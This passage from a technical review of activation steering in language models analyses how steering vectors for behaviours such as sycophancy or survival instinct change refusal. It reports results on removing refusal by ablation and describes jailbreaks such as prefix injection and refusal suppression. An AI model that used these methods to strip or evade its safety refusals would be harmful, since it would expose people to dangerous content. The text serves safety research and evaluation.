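A residual stream with 4,096 numbers can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so if models store more features than that through superposition, some directions must overlap. But two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in absolute value. Adding 4 units along one would move the activation by about 0.06 along the other. Random packing would therefore produce many tiny side effects rather than a large effect on one behavior.

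Superposition also remains a hypothesis in large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that although many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, this alone doesn't establish superposition as the cause. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as the simplest explanation for the entanglement in their benchmark and call it a candidate hypothesis. They say that to establish it, researchers would have to isolate the components that two behaviors share and show that the steering direction contains them.

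Larger overlaps may reflect real relations between concepts. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied token embeddings, the vectors that start the residual stream. They computed 28 directions in Gemma 3 models from pairs of opposites, such as kind and cruel, then shifted the embeddings of individual words along one direction and asked the model about the others. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model associate winter more with "kind". These side effects were proportional to the cosine similarity between the two directions. The overlaps also resembled the correlations in people's ratings of the same words. Transforming the embeddings to reduce the overlaps lowered the match with human ratings by about 20 percent.

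*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) offers a reason why directions overlap. In small models trained on correlated features, features that often occur together end up with overlapping directions because the overlap helps the model reconstruct its input. The directions for refusing and for warning about danger could overlap for a similar reason, since the two often occur in the same reply. This overlap would then be part of what the model has learned.

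The examples used to build a vector are another possible source. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction computed from a limited set of examples can pick up anything else that varies with the target behavior in those examples. The CAA sycophancy vector that made Llama 2 accept or reject statements in general may be such a case. Two vectors could overlap because of their datasets, even if the model represents the two behaviors separately.

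The overlap between two directions can also depend on how they are calculated. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares CAA vectors with vectors from a simple classifier. The two methods gave nearly the same direction for compassion in both models and for honesty in a Llama model, with average cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.99. For honesty in a Qwen model, the average was 0.80. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.80 can differ by as much as 0.63 in their cosine similarity to a third direction, such as refusal.

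### Overlap with the refusal direction

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* provides the clearest support for the argument. The study built CAA vectors for nine behaviors not explicitly connected with refusal, including sycophancy, openness, survival instinct and opposition to LGBTQ rights. It added them to six models at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests, presented either plain or with one of two simple attacks. Prefix injection tells the model to begin its reply with a sentence of agreement, and refusal suppression forbids apologies, disclaimers and words such as "cannot".

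The study summarized each vector's effect on safety as the average change in attack success rate (ASR) per unit of strength:

slope = (ASR at 1.5 − ASR at −1.5) / 3

It then computed a refusal direction for each model, following the method of Arditi and colleagues, and tested how well a vector's cosine similarity to that direction predicted its slope. The table shows the share of the variance in slopes that cosine similarity explained.

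| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

With prefix injection, which the study uses for its main result, cosine similarity explained at least 85 percent of the variance in every model except Qwen2.5 3B. As expected, vectors that pointed away from refusal, such as the one for sycophancy, raised the attack success rate, and vectors that pointed toward refusal lowered it. This held even for behaviors with no obvious connection to refusal. For example, the vector for coordinating with other AI systems pointed toward refusal and made the models harder to attack.

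The failure in Qwen2.5 3B is probably weak evidence about whether overlap explains off-target effects. With prefix injection, the nine vectors changed that model's attack success rate by only 1.4 points on average, compared with 13.5 points in Qwen2.5 7B, so there was almost no effect for overlap to explain. In the other two settings, the 3B model followed the same pattern as the other models.

The attacks also made the effect of steering easier to see. Qwen2.5 14B refused a plain request for instructions on counterfeiting money, with or without the sycophancy vector. With prefix injection, the unsteered model still refused, but the steered model complied. Overlap also predicted mistaken refusals. The Qwen models refused harmless requests more often as the strength of a vector pointing toward refusal increased, and less often with a vector pointing away from refusal.

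These correlations are strong but rest on nine vectors per model. For a correlation of −0.93 from nine points, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about −0.70 to −0.99, or 48 to 97 percent of the variance explained. The cosine similarities also fell into two groups, one positive and one negative, so a high correlation may mainly reflect the difference between the groups and be much weaker evidence that cosine similarity can rank the vectors within a group. Testing six models doesn't fully solve the problem, because all six vector sets came from the same nine datasets.

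### Removing the shared component

If overlap with the refusal direction causes the change in safety, removing the overlap should remove the change. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tests this by applying the ablation formula to each steering vector before adding it, instead of to the model's activations. This makes the vector exactly perpendicular to the refusal direction and leaves the model's own refusal signal alone.

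Most of the off-target effect remained in every model after the edit. Averaged over the three settings, the change in attack success rate shrank by 11 percent in Qwen2.5 3B, 15 percent in Gemma 7B, 19 to 20 percent in the larger Qwen models and 25 percent in Llama 2 7B. In Qwen2.5 14B with prefix injection, for example, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

Even the part of the effect that disappeared may not all be due to the refusal direction. Removing that component also shortens the steering vector, multiplying its length by √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine similarity between the two directions. If c is 0.5, the edited vector is 13 percent shorter, and weaker steering alone might reduce the effect. Removing an unrelated component of equal size would control for this.

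The study gives two possible reasons why some off-target effects remain after removing the steering vector's overlap with a refusal direction. Refusal may involve several directions, so a vector perpendicular to one can still overlap with others. Later layers may also recreate the refusal component from the rest of the vector.

Both reasons are compatible with the strong correlations. Suppose a vector with cosine similarity c to the refusal direction changes the attack success rate by −10c points through that direction, and by −40c points through other safety-related directions it also overlaps with. Cosine similarity then predicts the total change of −50c points perfectly, but removing the refusal component shrinks the change by only a fifth, because most of it comes from the other directions.

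In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) reduced the overlaps inside the model itself. They trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on overlap between its features, then adapted Gemma 2 2B to work with it. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" in a math problem, the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer. They report that the penalty made such replacements more isolated without reducing the model's math performance.

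They also derived an upper limit on the average error from changing one feature by an amount δ. The part of the limit that depends on the change is proportional to

δ² (d − 1) μ

where d is the number of features and μ is their average squared overlap. Small overlaps therefore guarantee limited damage, at least in their simplified linear model. Large overlaps allow more damage but don't guarantee it, and the formula doesn't identify which behavior will change. The experiment supports a role for overlap, though it concerns names in math problems, in a model retrained for the purpose.

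### A test across 67 behaviors

Ong and colleagues tested the argument on many more behaviors, from empathy and code explanation to refusal. For each behavior, they built a difference-in-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behavior and one suppressing it. They kept the vectors that changed the target behavior as intended, 52 of 67 in each of two Gemma 3 models and 47 in Qwen2.5 7B. The failures suggest that some behaviors may not have a direction, or at least not one that this method can find.

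They applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts and generated four replies each time. A separate model scored every reply on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The effect of one behavior's vector on a second behavior is the average slope of the second behavior's score as the vector's strength increases.

Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small control test, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. The off-target effects therefore seem to depend on the vectors' directions.

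Cosine similarity between directions explained little of the variation in off-target effects. Ong and colleagues left out one behavior at a time, fitted a line to the remaining pairs and predicted the effects that involved the missing behavior. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 6 percent of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1 percent in Gemma-3-12B and 19 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. They also tried variants, including one that gives less weight to directions in which the model's activations vary a lot anyway. The best measure for each model explained 22, 23 and 19 percent, respectively. These figures are generous because they chose the best measure after seeing the results.

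Overlap with the refusal direction did not predict the effect on refusal either. If overlap determined the effect, vectors closer to the refusal vector should have increased refusal more, but the correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. Their 95 percent intervals include zero but reach no higher than 0.19 in any model. A low cosine similarity to this refusal vector was therefore no evidence that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

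A single pattern accounted for about 64 percent of the variance in effects. Many vectors made replies either more terse or more elaborate, with more examples, explanation and unrequested suggestions. Two behaviors can thus change together because both depend on how much the model writes, although reply length alone explained at most 19 percent of the variance. Roughly half of the significant effects stayed largely the same when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern from the data.

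### When the two effects have opposite signs

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so even with better data it can't explain why steering toward A increases B while steering toward B decreases A. Thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty are one such pair in Gemma-3-4B. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs, including 39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen2.5 7B. A stricter test of each pair confirmed all 39 in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 it could check in Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

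When two steering vectors affect each other's target behaviors in opposite directions, any symmetric measure of overlap must get the sign of one effect wrong, because it makes the same prediction for both. This includes every variant of cosine similarity that Ong and colleagues tried.

The asymmetry makes sense if one considers what later layers do with a vector. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses an approximation for small changes to individual features. Applied to behaviors, it says that adding α units of a, the steering vector for behavior A, changes behavior B by about

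α (g_B · a)

where g_B is the direction in which a small change to the activation would increase B fastest. The reverse effect, from adding B's vector b, is α (g_A · b). These are dot products of two different pairs of vectors, and neither is the dot product of a and b.

For example, in a stream with two dimensions, the vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of zero. If g_A = (1, −0.5) and g_B = (0.5, 1), one unit of a raises A by 1 and B by 0.5, while one unit of b raises B by 1 but lowers A by 0.5. Both vectors work as intended, but they also have off-target effects of opposite signs, even though they don't overlap.

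The asymmetry argument is valid, but it explains only part of the failure. When the two effects in a pair have opposite signs, a symmetric measure can still get one of them right. Opposite signs occur in 18 to 26 percent of mutually significant pairs, so the best possible symmetric measure would predict the correct sign for 87 to 91 percent of all effects in mutually significant pairs. Cosine similarity falls far short of that, so something else must also contribute to the failure.

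Duan also tested whether overlap predicts how many later features a steered feature disturbs, using 300 sparse-autoencoder features in each of four models. In GPT-2 small, features whose directions had many close neighbors disturbed more features, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia 70M and Llama 3.1 8B, the best single predictor, ahead of overlap, was how strongly the direction affected the model's output probabilities.

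### Forecasting from unsteered text

To forecast off-target effects without steering, Ong and colleagues replaced the second steering vector with a probe, a direction trained to recognize a behavior. The method has four steps:

1. Collect 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies from the unsteered model and score them on all 67 behaviors.
2. Fit a linear map W that predicts the activation at a layer four or five layers after the steered one from the activation at the steered layer.
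3. For each behavior, train a probe r at that later layer to predict the score.
4. Multiply the steering vector v by the map and take the dot product with the probe.

The forecast for steering behavior i and measuring behavior j is therefore

(W vᵢ) · rⱼ

Each forecast uses a steering vector for the steered behavior and a probe for the measured behavior, so the forecast for steering i and measuring j can have the opposite sign from the forecast for steering j and measuring i.

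Ong and colleagues then checked the 10 percent of effects that the method predicted would be largest. The method correctly predicted the direction of change for 68 percent of them in Gemma-3-4B, 78 percent in Gemma-3-12B and 71 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50 to 58 percent of the time.

That doesn't establish an advantage over cosine similarity. The largest predictions from ordinary cosine similarity had the right direction 66, 75 and 67 percent of the time, and the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The forecasts were better at ranking the full set of effects for a new vector, with a rank correlation with the measured effects of 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for ordinary cosine similarity. The forecasts also cover behaviors for which no steering vector works.

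Neither method predicts the size of an effect well. The size depends mainly on how easily the measured behavior changes, whichever vector is used. The measured behavior alone explained 34 to 49 percent of the variation in size, while the steered behavior explained 5 to 15 percent. A list of the behaviors that other vectors had changed most identified the largest effects better than the forecast did, but making such a list requires steering experiments.

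A further test by Ong and colleagues suggests that the probes were the main weakness in the forecasts. They steered the models, recorded the actual change at the later layer and applied the same probes to it. The rank correlations were 0.33 to 0.45, not much better than with the predicted change. When they refitted the probes to the measured effects of other vectors, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70, so the later activations contained much of the information needed to predict the effects. The directions that best detect a behavior in ordinary text seem to differ from those along which steering changes it.

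### Seven behaviors at equal strength

Raj compared the CAA vectors for his seven behaviors at seven depths in four models. Each vector can affect six other behaviors, which gives 42 effects at each depth in each model and 1,176 in all. He made every added vector one fifth as long as a typical activation at its layer, so differences in strength could not hide the effect of direction.

The rank correlation of 0.29 between cosine similarity and effect took the signs of both into account. It was positive in every model, ranging from 0.21 to 0.37. When Raj compared only their sizes, without the signs, the correlation was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Cosine similarity therefore weakly predicted whether another behavior would increase or decrease, but was almost no help in predicting how much it would change. Squaring 0.29 gives about 8 percent, which is similar to the low figures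 Ong and colleagues found with ordinary cosine similarity.

The average effect on another behavior, measured as a change in the probability of an answer, was about 0.036 when the vector was applied at 42 percent of the model's depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. Effects that small leave little for any measure to predict, which may have weakened the overall correlation. The difference between depths also shows that later layers respond more to a vector applied at some depths than at others, even when its relative length is the same.

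### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things, as the next table shows.

| | *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* | Ong and colleagues | Raj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviors steered | 9 | 47 to 52 per model | 7 |
| Examples behind the vectors | Two answers to the same question | Prompts that express or suppress the behavior | Two answers to the same question |
| Outcome | Attack success rate | Scores for 67 behaviors | Answer probabilities for the other six behaviors |
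| Test prompts | 100 harmful requests, plain or with an attack | 96 prompts of six kinds | Two-option questions |
| Share of variance explained by cosine similarity | 85 to 91% in five of six models, with prefix injection | At most 23% | About 8%, from ranks |

The choice of models can't be the main reason the studies disagree, because all three include Qwen2.5 7B. In the first study, cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained 85 to 92 percent of the variance in safety effects in that model. Ong and colleagues found a correlation of −0.11 between a similar measure and the effect on refusal.

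The method used to build the vectors doesn't seem decisive either. Raj used CAA, as the first study did, and the two studies share six behaviors, but he found only a weak relationship. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the outcome, the refusal direction and the range of behaviors.

The outcome each study measured probably matters most. In the first study, every request was harmful, and the attacks brought some models close to the point where they stop refusing, so a modest push could change many answers. In Ong and colleagues' test, only 16 of the 96 prompts were borderline-harmful. Others asked the model to book a flight or fix code, where steering has little opportunity to change refusal. If a vector changed the refusal score by 0.6 points on the borderline prompts and not at all on the others, the average change would be 0.1, about the smallest effect their test could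 detect.

The studies also obtained their refusal directions differently. The first used Arditi and colleagues' method, which selects from many candidates the direction whose removal best suppresses refusal. This direction is likely to be close to one that later layers use to decide whether to refuse, so it may partly stand in for g_B in the approximation above. Ong and colleagues derived their vector from prompts that express or suppress refusal, at one layer shared by all behaviors. Their vector had to change refusal, but it didn't have to be the best of many candidates.

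The difference in the range of behaviors studied makes the contrast larger. Nine vectors in two distinct groups can produce a high correlation with a single outcome. Ong and colleagues fit one line to more than 2,000 pairs of behaviors, and some behaviors change much more easily than others. A measure that works well for refusal can still fail across behaviors that vary this much.

An experiment in Qwen2.5 7B could distinguish between two of these explanations by applying both sets of vectors to the same harmful requests and comparing each set with both refusal directions. If cosine similarity predicted the effects only when measured against the selected direction, the choice of direction would be the main reason for the disagreement. If it predicted them with either direction, the main reason would be the prompts.

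### Which premise fails

Overlap between two steering vectors does not reliably predict what else will change when one is applied. A steering vector is a direction that produces a behavior when added to a model's activations, but another vector's effect on that behavior depends on the direction later layers respond to, which may be different. These two directions seem close enough for cosine similarity to predict the effect when researchers select a refusal direction for its control over refusal and test it on harmful requests, but they are not close enough across many behaviors.

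Removing a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction is at best a partial remedy for its off-target effects. Even in the study where cosine similarity predicts these effects best, a vector edited to be perpendicular to the refusal direction can retain most of its influence on safety.

The two earlier premises are better supported. Most of the behaviors that Ong and colleagues tested have a direction that changes them, and refusal seems to have several. Directions also overlap, whether because of superposition, related meanings or the examples used to find them. A clearly negative cosine similarity between a steering vector and a well-tested refusal direction is therefore a reason to expect weaker refusal, but a vector with a similarity near zero still needs to be tested on harmful requests.

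## Differences between model families and sizes

Most of the studies described so far tested four models or fewer, so it is unclear how far their results apply to other models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier studies had tried these methods on only a handful of models. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

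None of the three methods produces a safety steering vector. DoLa is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the next-token predictions of later and earlier layers. Function vectors and task vectors transfer a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, from a prompt with worked examples to one without them. The study therefore doesn't show how often CAA fails, and it measures whether methods have their intended effect, not their off-target effects. It still matters for comparing side effects, because a vector that does nothing in a model has no side effects there and would look precise if only side effects were measured.

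### Five methods on the same tests

*SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compared five steering methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The 2026 version of the benchmark, SteeringSafety, adds Gemma 2 2B as a third main model and two smaller Qwen models to compare sizes. In the main runs, Siu and colleagues steer a model to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then test it in nine areas using 18 datasets in all.

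| Area | What the tests involve |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful requests |
| Explicit bias | Toxic statements about social groups, to agree or disagree with |
| Implicit bias | Multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotype |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Questions on passages that are altered, contradictory or lack the answer |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Factual questions drawn from Wikipedia |
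| Social behaviors | Sycophancy, favoring the developer's own products, posing as a person, and befriending users to keep them talking |
| Reasoning | Expert-level questions (GPQA) and school science (ARC) |
| Epistemic integrity | TruthfulQA, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it |
| Normative judgment | Moral dilemmas and political opinions |

Two of the methods use ablation. DIM follows Arditi and colleagues in removing a difference-in-means direction at every layer. ACE, short for affine concept editing, works at a single layer and does not set the component along the direction r to zero. It sets the component to its average on the contrasting examples, whose mean activation is m:

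x′ = x − (r · x) r + (r · m) r

For refusal, the contrasting examples are harmless prompts. Suppose the component along r is about 2 on harmless prompts and 10 on harmful ones. DIM sets both to 0, while ACE sets both to 2. Both methods remove the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along r, but ACE barely changes a typical harmless prompt. In both of the original models, DIM had the strongest target effects and the highest entanglement, while ACE had more moderate target effects and notably less entanglement. The formula may not fully explain this difference, since ACE also intervenes at fewer places.

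The other three methods, CAA, PCA and LAT, add a vector. PCA uses the direction along which the activations vary most, and LAT uses the direction along which the differences between randomly paired activations vary most.

### Effectiveness and entanglement

The benchmark condenses each set of results into two scores. If y is the unsteered score on a dataset, from 0 to 1, and y′ is the steered score, effectiveness is the average over the target datasets of

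(y′ − y) / (1 − y)

For refusal, y is the attack success rate, because the aim is to remove refusal. The formula measures how much of the possible improvement steering achieved. A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 counts as 0.25, because it covers a quarter of the remaining distance to 1, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as 0.50. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 counts as −1, so a dataset where the model already does well can dominate the average.

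Entanglement is the root mean square of the changes on the n datasets outside the target area:

√((1/n) Σ (y′ − y)²)

For example, suppose steering changes four off-target scores by −0.20, +0.05, 0 and −0.03. The squares are 0.04, 0.0025, 0 and 0.0009. Their average is 0.01085, and the square root of that is about 0.10.

A vector that changed all four scores by 0.10 would have the same entanglement score. A developer might accept those four modest changes but not the loss of 20 points on one safety test.

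Random variation also raises the score because squared errors cannot cancel. Each social behavior has only about 110 test prompts. If steering changed 10 percent of the verdicts on such a set, with gains and losses equally likely, the typical change in the score would still be √(0.1/110), or about 3 points.

Because squaring discards the signs, Siu and colleagues also split the squared score into a harmful and a beneficial part:

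entanglement² = harm² + benefit²

In the example, harm is 0.101 and benefit is 0.025, so 94 percent of the squared score comes from losses. Across the three main models and five methods, 515 of the 990 off-target changes were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes made up 84 percent of the squared total, so they were larger as well as more frequent. Part of this imbalance may come from the starting scores, since a model that already does well on a test has more room to fall than to rise.

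### Social behaviors change most

The next table gives the average entanglement in percentage points, with the harmful share in brackets. It leaves out political opinions, for which no answer counts as better.

| Affected area | Refusal removed | Hallucination reduced | Bias reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviors | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Normative judgment | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
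| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |

Removing refusal did the most damage, and it affected social behaviors most. Siu and colleagues report a 76 percent degradation in the worst case. One possible reason is that a good reply to some of the social prompts is a mild refusal, such as declining to pose as the user's friend.

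Reasoning changed by only about 1 point, whichever behavior was targeted, so a study that tested only reasoning would have found almost no off-target effects. The test format probably explains part of the gap between reasoning and social behavior, since reasoning questions take a single letter and social prompts take a reply of up to 64 tokens. GPT-4o judges the social replies, and Siu and colleagues advise treating those results as trends rather than precise measurements.

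Removing refusal mostly improved epistemic integrity. Ablating refusal had lowered TruthfulQA scores in Arditi and colleagues' models, so the improvement may come from the sneaking test.

### Results in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Averages over three models hide the differences between them. Removing refusal gives the cleanest comparison, because the target effect was similar in Llama and Qwen. The next table shows attack success rates on the validation prompts that Siu and colleagues used to choose their settings. The unsteered rates are upper limits, because the search for the best setting included a strength of zero and the unsteered rate therefore cannot exceed the best rate that any additive method achieved.

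| Model | Unsteered | DIM | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | at most 1.8% | no direction accepted | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | at most 1.2% | 79.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | at most 1.2% | 77.7% | 60.8% |

The off-target effects in Llama and Qwen were much less alike. Ablating refusal damaged moral judgment and raised explicit bias in Llama, but hardly changed either in Qwen. DIM removed refusal about as thoroughly in both models, so a weaker target effect can't explain why Qwen changed so little. Across all the models and methods, moral judgment fell by as much as 26 percent.

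Gemma's results are harder to compare because its averages exclude DIM, which was the most effective method in the other two models and had the most side effects. Siu and colleagues discarded any direction that changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much, and every DIM direction for refusal in Gemma failed that check.

Steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. Siu and colleagues report shifts of up to 19 percent to the left and 21 percent to the right. Across the steered runs, Llama gave neither of the two permitted answers to 67 percent of the political questions, and Gemma to 35 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for Qwen. Siu and colleagues therefore measured the shifts by comparing the probabilities of the two answer letters. A shift to the right means that the letter for the right-leaning opinion became the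 likelier of the two, even if the model would have written something else.

The effect of steering toward moral answers also varied widely between model families. Moral judgment improved by up to 21.2 percent in Llama, moderately in Gemma, and hardly at all in Qwen. In Llama, ACE and CAA also reduced intrinsic hallucination but increased extrinsic hallucination and both kinds of bias. Qwen did not show these side effects, but steering barely changed its moral judgment either, so their absence is not evidence that morality steering is safer in Qwen.

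The same caution applies to all three additive methods. The framework scales every direction to length 1 and tries strengths of at most 3, so the vector added at a layer is at most 3 units long in every model. Because activations are much longer in some models than in others, a vector of the same length could have a substantial effect in one model and a negligible effect in another.

Two results suggest that this happened. When Siu and colleagues dropped their check on harmless prompts, LAT and PCA raised Llama's attack success rate to 57.8 and 52.4 percent, but the rates in Gemma and Qwen stayed below 4 percent. They also tested the models on 180 multiple-choice questions about texts of up to 32,000 tokens. With CAA, Llama's score changed by as many as five questions. In Qwen2.5 7B, five of the six CAA vectors left the score unchanged, and the sixth changed it by one question. Some of Qwen's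 apparent precision may be due to weak steering, but this can't explain its ablation results, because ablation has no strength setting.

The scores on long texts are little help in judging whether steering reduced ability. No vector changed a score by more than 6.1 points, but three of the models had little ability to lose. Guessing among four options would score 25 percent, and without steering, Llama and Qwen2.5 1.5B each scored 26.1 percent and Qwen2.5 3B scored 30.6. Qwen2.5 7B started at 36.1 percent and stayed within 3.3 points of that. This one case is weak evidence against the losses on long texts that Luo and colleagues found, especially if the steering was weak.

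### The best layer

Raj's best layers were deeper in Qwen2.5 7B (61 to 68 percent of the model's depth) than in his Llama and Mistral models (34 to 50 percent). SteeringSafety's settings show the same tendency for refusal, but not for every behavior. The next table shows the average depth of the layers that Siu and colleagues selected for the five methods, as a percentage of the model's total depth.

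| Target | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 38% | 54% |
| Extrinsic hallucination | 45% | 58% |
| Explicit bias | 39% | 42% |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 35% | 38% |
| Implicit bias | 45% | 35% |

Only DIM and ACE had much effect on refusal, so their layers are the most informative. Their directions come from 38 and 44 percent of the depth in Llama, 54 and 68 percent in Qwen2.5 7B, and 61 to 75 percent in the two smaller Qwen models. The Qwen2.5 models therefore seem to have consistently later refusal layers. But Gemma's ACE direction comes from 54 percent, so Llama may be the unusual one. For the two kinds of bias and for intrinsic hallucination, the table shows no consistent difference.

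This complicates any comparison of families. Depth affects the results, since Raj's vectors had their largest off-target effects 42 percent of the way through the model. If researchers steer two models at the same depth, they may miss the best layer in one of them, but if they use the best layer in each, some of the difference in side effects may come from depth.

### Model size

Siu and colleagues also ran the benchmark on three sizes of Qwen2.5 and divided effectiveness by entanglement, so a higher ratio means more target effect per unit of side effect. For refusal, DIM and ACE have high ratios at every size, while the three additive methods stay between −0.13 and 0.31 because they hardly affect refusal.

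Because the unsteered attack success rate is close to zero, effectiveness is almost equal to the steered rate. Dividing the steered validation rate by the ratio therefore gives a rough estimate of entanglement.

| Model | DIM ratio | DIM entanglement (estimate) | ACE ratio | ACE entanglement (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.69 | 0.16 | 3.96 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7.63 | 0.09 | 8.54 | 0.08 |
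| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.62 | 0.17 | 9.68 | 0.06 |

As models get larger, the side effects of removing refusal shrink steadily with ACE, but with DIM they are smallest in the middle-sized model.

The pattern is much less stable for the other targets. For bias, DIM's ratio goes from −2.75 in the smallest model to 0.54 and then 6.88, where a negative ratio means that steering made the bias worse. For hallucination, it goes from 1.20 to −1.89 and then 0.49. LAT has the best ratio for bias at all three sizes, but no method does for hallucination. Some of these swings are probably due to small side effects in the denominator, where a slight change can alter the ratio greatly.

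*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* finds a clear size trend in Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Across the six models tested, its CAA vectors raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50. For example, steering Qwen2.5 14B toward self-awareness raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4 to 42 percent.

The table gives the study's regression results for prefix injection. For each model, it shows how much the attack success rate changes, per unit of steering strength, when a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction is 0.1 higher.

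| Model | Change in attack success rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −3.7 |
| Gemma 7B | −8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −12.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −19.3 |

The study concludes that larger models are more sensitive to a vector's alignment with refusal. This may be true, but the regression doesn't separate sensitivity from vector length. CAA vectors keep their natural length, which can differ between models, and cosine similarity ignores length. If the 32B model's vectors are longer relative to its activations, one unit of steering strength changes those activations proportionally more. Raj's method of giving every added vector the same relative length would test this.

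The two size comparisons overlap only at 3B and 7B, and they focus on different effects. The clearest results in SteeringSafety's size comparison are the side effects of removing refusal, while the other study treats the change in refusal as the side effect. SteeringSafety also measures refusal as a side effect, and found an average change of less than 1 point when the target was hallucination or bias. But it uses plain harmful requests, which leave most models far from complying, and its additive vectors may be weak. With prefix injection, CAA vectors had much larger effects in Qwen2.5 7B. A developer could therefore find no effect on refusal in SteeringSafety's tests and still have a model that is easier to jailbreak.

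Larger models seem to lose less ability and truthfulness when steered. Their TruthfulQA scores fell less when Arditi and colleagues ablated refusal, and their accuracy fell less when Sprejer and colleagues used Auto Steer. A larger model may thus keep more of its knowledge and fluency, yet lose more of its resistance to attacks. It is also less likely to produce the broken text that would alert a developer to a problem.

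### How much depends on the family

When a study tests only one model per family, a difference between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B may not generalize to their families. It could come from any other feature of the two models, such as their size, their post-training or the settings that researchers chose for them. In SteeringSafety, for example, the Gemma model has about a quarter as many parameters as the Llama model, and the two also differ in their layers, strengths and accepted directions.

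The regression results above vary more within the Qwen family than between families at a similar size. The four Qwen models range from +0.1 to −19.3 points, a spread of about 19, while the three models with about 7 billion parameters range from −3.7 to −12.5, a spread of about 9. Someone who tested only Qwen2.5 3B would have concluded that the Qwen family is barely affected.

Starting scores can also create or hide a family difference. The over-refusal experiment by Goyal and Daumé is useful here because it included two Llama models. Under jailbreaks, the smaller Llama lost only about half as much safety as the larger one, which made it look more like Gemma, but it also started with a much higher score. A score near the top of the scale usually needs a stronger push to move it by the same number of points. The log-odds of a score p allow for this:

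ln(p / (1 − p))

For Llama 3.1 8B, the largest drop, from 0.55 to 0.25, lowers the log-odds by 1.30, from 0.20 to −1.10. For Llama 3.2 3B, the drop from 0.92 to 0.77 lowers them by 1.23, from 2.44 to 1.21. The next table shows the same calculation for the smallest and largest losses among the five methods.

| Model | Unsteered safety | Loss in score | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.19 to 0.30 | 0.78 to 1.30 |
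| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 0.08 to 0.15 | 0.78 to 1.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.05 to 0.18 | 0.20 to 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.16 | 0.41 to 0.65 |

On this scale, the two Llama models lose almost the same amount, and both lose more than the other two models. This is better evidence for a family effect than a comparison of single models would be, although one matching pair could be a coincidence.

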